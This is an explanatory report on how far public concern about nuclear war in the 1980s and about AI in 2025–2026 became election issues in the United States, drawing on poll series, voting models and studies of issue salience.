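# Nuclear War and AI Risk as Election Issues: Voter Priority and Electoral Leverage

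## From public concern to electoral threat

In the United States, public opinion influences policy partly through elections, because a politician who expects voters to punish a position has a reason to drop it. Nuclear war in the early 1980s and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 and 2026 are useful cases for studying when politicians come to expect this. Both dangers could be catastrophic, and the public broadly supported government action in both periods.

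The nuclear freeze was a 1980s proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its supporters put it on local ballots and brought it to Congress. People have often claimed since then that nuclear war was among American voters' top concerns at the time, which can be checked against polls from the period.

Proposals to regulate AI range from safety testing of the most capable models to rules for chatbots that children use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the public broadly favours strong regulation but ranks AI low compared with other issues. AI risk, meaning large-scale or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, is only one part of this debate. Complaints about data centers, jobs or electricity bills are separate and may move different voters.

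### Why broad support need not worry a politician

Breadth of support is the share of people who say they favour a policy when a pollster asks about it alone. Respondents can say yes without considering what they would give up for the policy, and some had never thought about it before the interview.

Suppose four in five residents of a town would like the public library to open on Sundays. The mayor refuses, but at the next election nearly all of them vote based on property taxes, schools or party, so she loses almost no votes by refusing. She also plans to remove the parking spaces from one shopping street. Most of the town is mildly in favour, but the street's forty shopkeepers are furious, come to every council meeting and will remember on election day whose plan it was. She has more reason to worry about the shopkeepers than about the residents who want the library open on Sundays.

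Sunday opening has wide support and low salience. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds when they judge politicians, as distinct from what they think about it. A standard model of voting, which Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out, makes the distinction exact. A voter compares her own position on each issue with the candidate's, multiplies each distance by a weight, and adds up the results. In its simplest form:

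U = a − B × Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|

U is how much the voter likes the candidate, Sⱼ is the voter's position on issue j, Qⱼ is the candidate's position, and bⱼ is the weight the voter gives the issue. The constants a and B only set the scale. The voter's weights add up to 1, so an issue can gain weight only if others lose it. A poll on a single policy measures Sⱼ but not bⱼ, which determines whether a candidate who disagrees with the voter on that issue loses any support for it.

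An issue's priority is its rank when people must weigh it against other issues. National rankings are averages, so they can hide an issue public, the minority of citizens who care strongly about one issue and follow what politicians do on it. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that people who attach great personal importance to a policy question think about it often, see rival candidates as further apart on it, and base their presidential preferences partly on it. Their opinions on it are also unusually stable. He described the American public as made up of many small issue publics, with most people belonging to very few.

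An issue has electoral leverage when it can change what politicians do because they expect it to win or lose them votes. Since leverage depends on politicians' expectations, an issue can have it before it changes any votes, and can lack it if it changed votes without anyone in office noticing.

### What survey questions can measure

Most evidence on salience and priority comes from surveys, and the figures depend heavily on how the pollster puts the question.

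The oldest format is the most-important-problem question, which people answer in their own words. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports that George Gallup developed it in the 1930s and that pollsters used it in more than 450 surveys between 1950 and 2011. Gallup still asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Because the interviewer suggests no answers, a mention is good evidence that the issue was already on the person's mind.

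A low figure is harder to interpret because answers vary widely and change quickly. In the surveys behind WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents gave the most common single term, inflation. In Gallup's polls, 19% of respondents named immigration in December 2025, 10% in January 2026 and 20% in February.

Wlezien identified a deeper difficulty, which is that the answers mix an issue's importance with current conditions. People name a problem when the issue matters to them and things are going badly on it. Their choice also depends on what else is going wrong, so mentions of nuclear war could fall during a recession even if nobody had become less afraid of it. In Gallup data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that economic mentions rose as leading economic indicators worsened, and that foreign-policy mentions rose with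 Americans' dislike of Russia. Changing the word "problem" to "issue" does little to help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared the two wordings in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found strikingly similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of issue importance was still missing.

The words "this country" and "today" in the question also affect the answers, especially for global and future dangers. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned 906 members of a national panel to four versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. Among those asked instead for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted to prevent it, 25% named the environment and 10% the economy. A telephone survey that November produced a similar shift.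 Mentions of nuclear weapons rose only from 0% to 2% in the panel experiment, so the new wording does not substantially raise mentions of every long-term danger. It is also unclear how much the higher figures would matter to politicians, since people vote for national offices, usually with current problems in mind.

In a choice-from-a-list question, the pollster supplies the issues and the respondent picks one. YouGov, for instance, asks "Which of these is the most important issue for you?" The format forces a trade-off and makes issues easy to compare, but the results depend on what the list includes. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. The economy was the answer of 58% of those who saw it on a list and 35% of those who had no list. If the pollster leaves an issue off, it will score close to zero however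 much people care about it, which is a real risk for a newer issue such as AI. Changes in format can also make earlier and later results hard to compare. Until June 2025, YouGov had respondents rate every issue and then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since then, it has shown them all the issues at once.

In a factor-rating question, pollsters ask respondents how much a named issue mattered to their vote, without making them choose between issues. This can reveal an issue that influenced many votes but was the main factor in few. It cannot establish priority, because respondents can rate every issue as very important. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports that when Americans rated 13 national problems one at a time in a similar format in April 2026, majorities called six of them "a very big problem".

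Researchers disagree about whether people's own ratings of an issue's importance predict their votes. The National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of American voters, added new questions on issue importance to its 1979 pilot and its 1980 survey. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels 1985) found no evidence that the issues people called important counted for more in their choice of candidate. Krosnick found that they did, at least for people with the strongest feelings. Both results could hold if self-ratings help predict the votes of the few people who feel strongly but are of little use for predicting everyone else's. Either way, a high factor rating is weak evidence that an issue decided votes.

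### From concern to changed votes

A danger can threaten a politician's seat only if people are concerned about it, rank it high among their concerns, and see a difference between the candidates on it. Some of them must then vote differently because of it, and politicians must notice or expect this.

Public concern often fails to become an electoral threat because voters see little difference between the candidates, and wide agreement among voters can be the reason. In *Congress*, the political scientist David Mayhew (1974) treated members of Congress as "single-minded seekers of reelection", though he granted that this does "some violence to the facts". Such members spend much of their effort on what he called position taking, which means making statements that please voters, whether or not anything comes of them. Mayhew observed that members declare their positions loudly where a constituency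 is united and waffle where it is divided. When three quarters of voters like a policy, both candidates therefore have reason to endorse it in general terms. Their positions converge, which leaves voters little to choose between on that issue. Krosnick's findings suggest that an issue public may still see a gap that others miss.

Seeing a difference between candidates on an issue does not by itself change a vote. Many people who care about the issue already support the candidate who agrees with them, for reasons of party or ideology. Others hold their opinion only because their party does. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) points to evidence that partisans readily adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate.

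An illustration with invented numbers shows how much can drain away between the first step and the ballot. Suppose that 75% of voters favour a rule, and that 3% of all voters make their choice on it. Of that 3%, suppose 60% see a difference between the candidates, which leaves 1.8% of the electorate. Their net lean is 60 points: 80% of them prefer the candidate who backs the rule and 20% prefer the opponent. Half of the people on each side would otherwise have voted for the other candidate. The net share of voters who switch is then

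0.03 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0054, or 0.54%.

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so it changes the margin by two votes. Together, the switches move the margin by about 1.1 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race.

Broad support affects the margin only to the extent that it tilts the small group who vote on the issue, so the 75% figure does not enter the calculation. If that group's net lean rose from 60 to 70 points, the issue would move the margin by about 1.3 points. If instead the share voting on the issue doubled to 6%, it would move the margin by about 2.2 points. If both candidates endorsed the rule, so that only a tenth of the issue's voters still saw a difference between them, the effect would shrink to about 0.2 points.

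The arithmetic counts only people who would vote anyway and who switch sides in a general election. It leaves out turnout, donations and primaries. An issue can bring people to the polls or keep them at home, and each voter gained or lost this way moves the margin by one vote. Donors who care about one issue can affect races where they can't vote. Primaries draw far fewer voters than general elections. If a party's primary drew a third as many voters as the general election, and all of the 3% voted in it, they would make up 9% of the primary's voters.

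### What politicians anticipate

The largest omission is that politicians act before the votes come in, based on guesses about what voters might do, and they have reason to be nervous. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024), a statistical study of 14,710 House contests from 1954 to 2020, estimates that an incumbent's chance of losing has stayed high and roughly constant, even though the average incumbent advantage has ranged between 2 and 10 points. Individual districts can swing far from the average. Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader in the House, regularly won his Texas district by 35 points or more, but after his indictment and resignation in 2006, a Democrat won the seat by more than 8 points.

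Mayhew did not think that members fear every vote, since most individual roll calls get little notice at home. But some issues have what he called "alert publics", and some interest groups watch how every member votes and try to reward or punish them for it. Occasionally a single vote attracts wide public attention. One of his examples is the Senate's 1963 vote on the nuclear test-ban treaty.

Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) extended this reasoning to voters who are not yet paying attention. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, legislators consider both the preferences that attentive citizens already hold and the "potential preferences" of everyone else. They estimate the direction and strength of those potential preferences and how likely something is to arouse them. People are more likely to notice a policy's effects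 when the effects are large, come early and fall on their neighbours, and when someone prominent is complaining. The harm from a catastrophic risk would be enormous, but until it happens there may be no injured neighbours, so voters' attention depends a good deal on whether someone prominent complains. Arnold also described how leaders in Congress protect members by hiding an unpopular measure inside a larger bill, which makes it harder for voters to trace its effects to a member's vote.

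A president can be guided by fear of public opinion that has not yet surfaced and that polls do not detect. Zaller gives the example of John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters were so deeply committed to Vietnam, but Kennedy acted as though they were, and Zaller thinks he was quite possibly right about them.

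## How high nuclear war ranked among American voters' concerns

Nuclear war worried most Americans in the early 1980s, and large majorities wanted an arms agreement with the Soviet Union. But most of those who worried about it still ranked other problems higher. In four Gallup surveys between October 1982 and February 1984, more than twice as many people named unemployment as named fear of war. Fear of war first became the most common answer in January 1985, nearly three months after Ronald Reagan won his second term.

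### Gallup's series from 1982 to 1990

Gallup asked its most-important-problem question throughout the decade and let people name up to three problems. The figures below come from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, which covers selected months. The last column adds the percentages for unemployment, the cost of living and the economy in general, so someone who named two of these is counted twice.

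| Gallup survey | Fear of war, nuclear war, international tensions | Other international problems | Most-named other problem | Economic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3% | 2% | Unemployment, 61% | 90 |
| April 1983 | 11% | 2% | Unemployment, 54% | 80 |
| October 1983 | 14% | 7% | Unemployment, 41% | 57 |
| February 1984 | 11% | 11% | Unemployment, 29% | 44 |
| January 1985 | 27% | not listed | Unemployment, 20% | 37 |
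| July 1986 | 22% | not listed | Unemployment, 23% | 34 |
| April 1987 | 23% | not listed | Unemployment, 13% | 28 |
| September 1988 | 5% | 4% | Budget deficit and the economy in general, 12% each | 23 |
| April 1990 | 1% | not listed | Drugs, 30% | 11 |

The fear-of-war category could also include people who worried about a conventional war or about relations with the Soviet Union in general, so the share who had nuclear war itself in mind was probably smaller than the figures in the first column.

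Part of the jump from 11% to 27% between February 1984 and January 1985 may come from how Gallup sorted the answers. In February 1984 it counted other international problems separately, at 11%, but the surveys from 1985 to 1987 have no such category. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics warns that the wording of the categories varied between surveys. If Gallup was by then counting those answers under fear of war, the comparable figure for February 1984 would be as high as 22%, and the rise would be about 5 points instead of 16. The two categories together made up 5% in October 1982, 13% in April 1983 and 21% in October 1983. Most of the increase would then have come in 1983, with fairly little change from then until 1987.

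Fear of war ranked first in January 1985 partly because Gallup split economic worries into several categories. Unemployment, the cost of living and the general state of the economy together drew 37 mentions for every 100 people, compared with 27 for fear of war. Government spending and the budget deficit drew another 18.

Economic mentions fell by 53 points between October 1982 and January 1985, while mentions of fear of war rose by 24. Some of that rise may reflect the end of the recession rather than greater fear. Gallup's pollsters reasoned similarly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan*, written during George H. W. Bush's presidency. They said that mentions of international tensions had ranged from 63% in 1963 to 22% in 1986, and had gone lower only twice, both times because severe economic distress overrode almost every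 other concern. By that account, the recession hid some concern about war in the early 1980s, but even the mid-1980s figures were low for the Cold War.

By September 1988, only 5% named fear of war. The economy cannot explain this later fall, because economic mentions had also dropped, to 23%, which should have left more room for other worries. By then Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the danger seemed to be receding.

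To help fill the gaps between these months, Gallup (2004) averaged all its most-important-problem surveys within each presidential election year and rescaled the answers to total 100%. In both of Reagan's presidential elections, the economy outranked all international problems combined, by 64% to 13% in 1980, the year of the Iran hostage crisis, and by 47% to 23% in 1984. In 1968, during the Vietnam War, international problems outranked the economy by 42% to 7%.

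*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a University of Chicago master's thesis, uses 69 surveys from 1982 to 1994 that asked about the country's main concern. Powell compared all the answers about nuclear war and arms control with all those about jobs and the economy. The economy ranked higher in every year. The gap was smallest in 1985, which agrees with Gallup's table.

*West European Attitudes Toward Nuclear Weapons* (Adler, 1986) reports that when the pollster Louis Harris surveyed eight countries in April 1984, he found that the threat of war and nuclear weapons were among the greatest concerns of Americans, West Europeans and the Japanese. This is good evidence that the concern was widespread. It does not conflict with Gallup's results, since an issue can be among people's greatest concerns and still rank well behind unemployment.

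### Support for a freeze

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* clearly shows the difference between priority and breadth of support. Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults for it in late October and November, weeks after the poll in which 3% had named fear of war. Respondents again put economic problems first among those facing the country, but when asked for the biggest foreign policy problem, a quarter named war or the arms race, more than named anything else. In the 1978 survey, so few people had mentioned war that the council did not report the figure.

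Nuclear war was thus the public's leading foreign policy concern at a time when foreign policy ranked low among national concerns. An activist who looked at the foreign policy question would have thought the issue mattered much more to voters than a campaign manager who looked at the national one, even though both had read their poll correctly.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that three-quarters of the public favoured arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. More than half thought the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets also agreed to stop. Only minorities wanted to stop unilaterally or to keep building regardless of what the Soviets did. A strong majority also preferred a freeze "right now if the Soviets would agree" to the Reagan administration's position of building up American weapons first. The council put the same questions to 341 leaders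 in government, business, the press and other fields, and four-fifths supported a mutual halt.

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), written for a National Academies volume on the medical implications of nuclear war, the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies and found a similar consensus. She put support for a mutual freeze at 77%, with little difference between men and women, young and old, or rich and poor. Most people opposed a freeze by the United States alone.

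This support did not depend on friendly feelings towards the Soviet Union. Smith's *Red in the Morning* tracks both attitudes in the General Social Survey, a long-running national study. The share of Americans who expressed extreme dislike of the Soviet Union rose from about 23% in 1974–75 to 45% in 1982. Support for major efforts to reach a nuclear arms agreement also rose, from 58% in 1975 to 71% in 1984. Support for higher military spending went above 60% in 1980, halved by 1982 and fell to 15% in 1985. Smith took this drop to mean that people thought the build-up had gone far enough, not that they had turned against the military. Many voters evidently wanted both strong forces and negotiations, so a politician could please many of them without endorsing the freeze.

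Very few supporters of a nuclear freeze acted on their view. Fiske found that the typical person did not write to a newspaper or a member of Congress, join or give money to an antinuclear organisation, or sign a petition. This did not surprise her, because most people do little in politics beyond voting, if that. Politicians would therefore never hear from most of the 77% who favoured a freeze.

### Whether the question hid the concern

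Gallup asked about problems facing "this country today", so people who cared a great deal about nuclear war may have thought it did not fit the question. If so, the low figures would be due more to the wording than to a lack of public concern.

In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986), Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick tested whether the wording of survey questions explained why people seldom mentioned nuclear war. Their experiments compared open questions with closed ones, and questions about the nation with questions about the world. They concluded that the wording was not the reason.

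Later experiments suggest that question wording has a modest effect. When Yeager and colleagues asked about "the world" instead of "the country" in 2009, the share who named war or peace in general rose from 1% to 8%, and the share who named nuclear weapons rose from 0% to 1%. In their telephone experiment, 3% named nuclear weapons when asked about future threats to the world. The Cold War had been over for nearly two decades, so people had less reason to think of nuclear weapons under any wording. Still, an effect of this size would have left most of the 1982 gap, when unemployment led fear of war by 58 points.

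Many more Americans expressed concern about nuclear war when pollsters asked about each worry separately than when they asked for the country's top problem. In 1983 the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly & White began asking Americans, for *Time* magazine, whether each of several problems worried them "a lot, a little, or not at all". Powell reports that in a survey that ended on December 8, 1983, 60% said the possibility of nuclear war worried them a lot and another 25% said a little. In a survey with the same date, 18% named a nuclear concern as the country's top problem and 52% named an economic one.

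Only the second question made people choose between problems, so the 18% is the better guide to what might have decided votes, though even that is probably too high.

### How likely people thought nuclear war was

People might give a catastrophe low priority because they think it won't happen. Fiske found some support for this. The average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years, and people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance over a lifetime at one in three on average. In a Chicago survey, however, the average was one in two.

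National polls also found that a large minority expected nuclear war. Powell collected 44 questions about its likelihood and averaged the answers by year. About 40% of respondents called nuclear war likely or inevitable in 1982, 39% in 1983, and 23% in 1991. These averages are rough because some questions asked about the next few years and others set no time limit. The 1986 figure of 12.5% is best ignored because it comes from one survey and half of it concerns war with China.

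Gallup found even greater pessimism about world war. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. The question did not mention nuclear weapons, but Fiske notes that in polls since 1946, 63% to 79% of Americans believed any major war would become nuclear, so most of those who expected a world war probably expected a nuclear one.

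Disbelief can therefore be only part of the explanation, because even the lower estimates implied great personal danger. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, and compared them to a friend of hers with cancer who faced similar odds. The friend felt afraid when asked about it, but she seldom thought about the disease, believed she could do nothing to change her chances, and went on with her normal life.

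Americans described themselves in much the same way when *Newsweek* asked them in the autumn of 1981 to choose among three statements about nuclear war. 18% said that they frequently thought and worried about it, while 47% said that they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. When the magazine asked a similar question in March 1982, the shares were 19% and 49%. These answers help reconcile Fiske's finding that people seldom worried with the *Time* surveys, in which most people said they worried a lot. About half the public could express fear when an interviewer asked about nuclear war but did not feel it most of the time, so they were unlikely to have it in mind when they judged a candidate.

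An issue public would most likely be found among the 18% or 19% who worried often, though some of them may have had little interest in politics. Powell cites Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's study of American high school seniors surveyed between 1975 and 1984, which distinguished nuclear concern from nuclear despair. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government than others and more inclined to take part in politics. Students who thought that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive were less interested and distrusted political institutions. If adults were similar, convincing people that nuclear war was likely could have made some of them less willing to base their vote on it.

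Fear may also have affected people's private decisions more than their political ones. In telephone surveys from April and October 1990, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* found that the more people feared that nuclear war was likely, the less likely they were to be saving money. This is a correlation, and another trait, such as general pessimism, could explain both. But it fits the idea that people took the danger seriously without expecting politics to remove it.

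### *The Day After*

The autumn of 1983 was a good test of whether vivid images could push nuclear war up the public's list of concerns. On October 30, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze much of the planet. On November 20, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Antinuclear groups advertised a telephone number that viewers could call for advice on writing to Congress and joining freeze organisations.

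The *Time* surveys from before and after these events show almost no change in how much people worried. Powell reports that 51% worried a lot about nuclear war in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in early December. Nearly all of the increase came before the film and was most likely related to the Soviet Union shooting down a South Korean airliner on September 1. The share who worried at least a little was 86% in September and 85% in December. People also did not come to think nuclear war was more likely, although pollsters asked about it more often from November onwards.

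The film may have had more effect on salience. In early December, 18% named a nuclear concern as the country's top problem, twice the 1983 average of 9%. But Gallup's figure for fear of war had already reached 14% in October, and it was back at 11% in February 1984, so any effect of the film on the public's priorities was small and brief. The national figures also combine viewers and non-viewers, so they can't be used to separate the film's effect from that of the publicity about nuclear winter or the rest of that autumn's Cold War news.

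Powell suggests that the public already feared nuclear war about as much as it could, and some evidence supports this. As early as March 1982, 53% of Americans told the *Los Angeles Times* that they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war. After the broadcast, a Denver teacher told *The New York Times* that his students had gone into the film with a tremendous fear of nuclear war and had come out with the same feeling. By November 1985, the share who would not want to survive had risen to 63%, so people may have come to imagine nuclear war as worse, even though they did not worry about it much more. The film did affect Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

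### Nuclear war's rank in each election year

Nuclear war was a minor national priority in 1982. About two weeks before the midterm elections, fear of war stood at 3% in Gallup's poll, level with crime, moral decline and dissatisfaction with government. Unemployment, the cost of living, the general economy and government spending all ranked higher. That same autumn, voters in many places approved nuclear freeze measures, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that war and the arms race were the leading foreign policy concern. People who remember nuclear war as a dominant issue of 1982 may be remembering the size of the freeze movement and the broad support for its proposal.

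Nuclear war was probably the largest concern outside the economy in 1984, but it ranked far below the economy. In February, fear of war was at 11%, level with other international problems and just below the budget deficit, while unemployment was at 29%. Over the whole year, all international problems together were named about half as often as the economy. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics has no reading between February 1984 and January 1985, so the rise in fear of war to 27% could have begun before the November election. Even if it did, the yearly averages make it very unlikely that nuclear war overtook the economy before the vote.

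The claim that nuclear war was a top concern is best supported for 1986. That July, 22% named fear of war and 23% named unemployment, a difference too small to be meaningful in this kind of survey. Gallup's yearly figures also show international and economic concerns close together in 1986, for the first time since the early 1970s. But 1986 was a midterm year, nearly three years after the Senate had defeated a freeze resolution, and the economic categories combined still drew 34 mentions per 100 respondents, compared with 22 for fear of war.

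In April 1987, more people named fear of war than any other problem. But in September 1988, two months before the presidential election, 5% named it, fewer than named the budget deficit, the economy, drugs, unemployment or poverty.

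## How high AI ranks among American voters' concerns

AI ranked lower among Americans' concerns in 2026 than nuclear war did for most of the 1980s. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, 3% named fear of war in October 1982, during a deep recession, and 27% did in January 1985. Gallup's category for computers and technology, the one most likely to include worries about AI, stayed at or below 1% between November 2025 and September 2026. Yet large majorities wanted AI regulated, and about a third of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote.

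### Support for regulation

The broadest recent support for AI safeguards comes from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91% called guardrails on AI important, and 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The 86% figure is more useful because those respondents accepted a specific tradeoff, while calling guardrails important doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Still, many people would not notice slower development, and those who dislike AI might welcome it. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze was about 77% in the 1980s, so AI safety standards seem at least as popular, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

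Voters can support AI safety standards without supporting a pause in development. CNBC asked whether companies should pause work on advanced AI or keep developing it while Congress works on regulations. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted development to continue and 27% favoured a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). A Republican candidate could therefore endorse regulation in general terms, reject a pause, and still agree with most of these voters.

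### Opinion of AI has worsened

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good, 52% think it does equal amounts of both, and 9% think it does more good. The share who believe it does more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to roughly its 2023 level.

Adults under 30, however, have become hostile to AI only recently. The share who thought it did more harm than good was 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, but 47% in 2026. In addition, 41% now have no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier.

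In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting more harm had risen 11 points since April 2025. Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 55% and Gallup's 39% probably comes from the answer choices, since about half of Gallup's respondents chose the middle option and Quinnipiac reported no such option.

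Other pollsters also found more pessimism than hope. NBC News (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 adults and reported in early September that 70% were more worried than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), based on a February survey, also found more pessimism than hope about the next 20 years. Greater use has not made AI more popular. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

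The parties' voters view AI differently, but each side is divided. In a September survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, people who voted for Trump in 2024 viewed AI favourably by 50% to 44%, while Kamala Harris's voters viewed it unfavourably by 59% to 39% (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

### AI on the most-important-problem question

Few people name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists "advancement of computers/technology" at 1% in both August and September 2026. The category was at 1% in four of the eleven monthly readings since November 2025 and below half a percent in the other seven. In July, about three of the 1,200 people interviewed gave an answer in this category, according to the detailed tables in Gallup (2026).

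Gallup could be counting some concern about AI in other categories. A person who fears losing a job to a chatbot might answer "jobs", which Gallup would count as unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September 2026, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 2%.

Economic distress cannot explain the low figure for technology either, though it might explain the one for nuclear war in 1982. In September 2026, unemployment, the cost of living and the economy in general drew 25 mentions per 100 people, compared with 90 in October 1982. The closest match from the 1980s is April 1987, when the same three categories drew 28 mentions and fear of war stood at 23%. Americans in 2026 had about as much room for other worries, but they named technology far less often than Americans in 1987 named fear of war. They also named technology less often than war,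 as 7% mentioned the war in the Middle East and another 2% mentioned war in general or fear of war.

### What happens when pollsters put AI on the list

Few voters choose AI as the top issue even when it is on a list, which suggests that it does badly on Gallup's question not only because nobody reminds people of it. Echelon Insights (2026), a polling firm founded by Republican strategists, asks voters to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" from 16 issues, including AI, and then the second biggest. AI was the first choice of 1% in June. The news site Puck published results for the same question in which AI had 1% in April (Puck, 2026) and 2% in July (Puck, 2026).

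AI scores far higher when people don't have to choose between issues. An AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, 2026, found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. This is the most favourable recent figure for AI as an election issue, but in the same poll 64% said the same of the war in Iran, 69% of health care and 84% of the cost of living.

The table compares these polls, starting with the question that required the least choice between issues and ending with the open-ended one.

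| What people were asked to do | Date (2026) | AI or technology | Cost of living | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | October | 35% | 84% | EconoTimes |
| Name priorities for the president and Congress | September | 16% | 60% | Boudreau |
| Choose the biggest and second-biggest issue from a list | July | 4% | 45% | Puck |
| Choose the single biggest issue from the same list | July | 2% | 29% | Puck |
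| Name the most important problem in their own words | September | 1% | 13% | Gallup |

Every issue loses support when people have to choose, but AI loses much more than the cost of living does. The cost of living leads AI by a little over two to one in the first row and by about fourteen to one in the fourth. Many people evidently regard AI as one important issue among several, but very few put it first.

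AI also ranks low in competitive districts. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) polled 1,500 likely voters in May, and 1% chose AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority, compared with 15% who chose government corruption. Progressive and Republican pollsters both put AI at 1% or 2%, so the sponsors' politics probably don't explain the result.

The word "today" in these questions could lower the number of people who name a danger they expect in the future. Pew Research Center (2026) left out that word in July when it asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their district's congressional candidates to discuss. Of those voters, 7% said immigration, 5% health care and 4% foreign policy. AI does not appear in the published results, which omit answers below 4%. A question about future threats to the world would probably raise AI's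 share, as it did for the environment in 2009, but candidates have more reason to care about what voters want to hear from them now.

### Whether AI has risen faster than other issues

People who expect AI to become a major election issue sometimes point to its growth rather than its current rank. Their best evidence comes from Navigator Research's surveys, in which the share naming AI as a priority rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% in September 2026. That nine-point rise is well beyond normal sampling error for a national poll. The cost of living, the largest issue at 60%, could not have grown by the same proportion, because doubling would take it past 100%.

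Growth looks different when measured in percentage points, because a small relative change in a large issue can involve more voters than a doubling of a tiny one. Between April and July 2026, the share of voters who put AI first or second on Echelon's list rose from 3% to 4%, while the share for immigration rose from 13% to 18%. In Gallup's series, the share naming the cost of living rose from 8% in February to 16% in August. The share naming the war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February to 8% in April, after fighting with Iran began to dominate the news.

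AI has risen quickly from a very low base on a question that lets people name several priorities, but when people must pick one issue, its rise is too small to distinguish from chance. Concern also does not appear to have climbed steadily since 2024, because Gallup found attitudes toward AI improving until 2025.

### What people are worried about

Job loss is the most widespread specific concern about AI. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%. People who expect job losses may not be very worried about them, especially if their own jobs are secure. But job loss has an advantage over catastrophe as an election issue, because voters can know someone who has lost a job.

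Distrust of companies is nearly as common. Only 27% told Gallup that they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Republicans were the most trusting, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any party group. Quinnipiac found that growing majorities feared that AI would harm education and that it would take away jobs.

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, have become a political issue because of their local effects. In December 2025, 32% of Americans told Navigator Research that they opposed building one in their community. By September 2026, 58% did, and the share who strongly opposed it had risen from 17% to 36%. Boudreau lists electricity first among people's reasons, with 44% worried that data centers would use too much energy and raise utility bills. Another 38% worried about water, and 24% about secrecy and residents'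 lack of a say.

Other polls also found more opposition than support, though at different levels. In a Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed a data center in their community and 21% favoured one. In a CNBC poll, 63% opposed one within 10 miles of their home and 13% favoured it, leaving about a quarter with no firm view. Democrats were the most opposed, at 80%. MAGA supporters were split, with 40% opposed and 29% in favour, so a planned data center could divide Trump's voters in its district.

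Dislike of data centers extends beyond people who live near them. *What Is a Populist?*, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reports that 44% of voters expect new AI data centers to have a negative effect on the country, while 19% expect a positive one. Opposition had grown most among suburban women, Midwestern voters and people aged 30 to 54, rather than among those closest to construction. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, which found that concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown over the past year.

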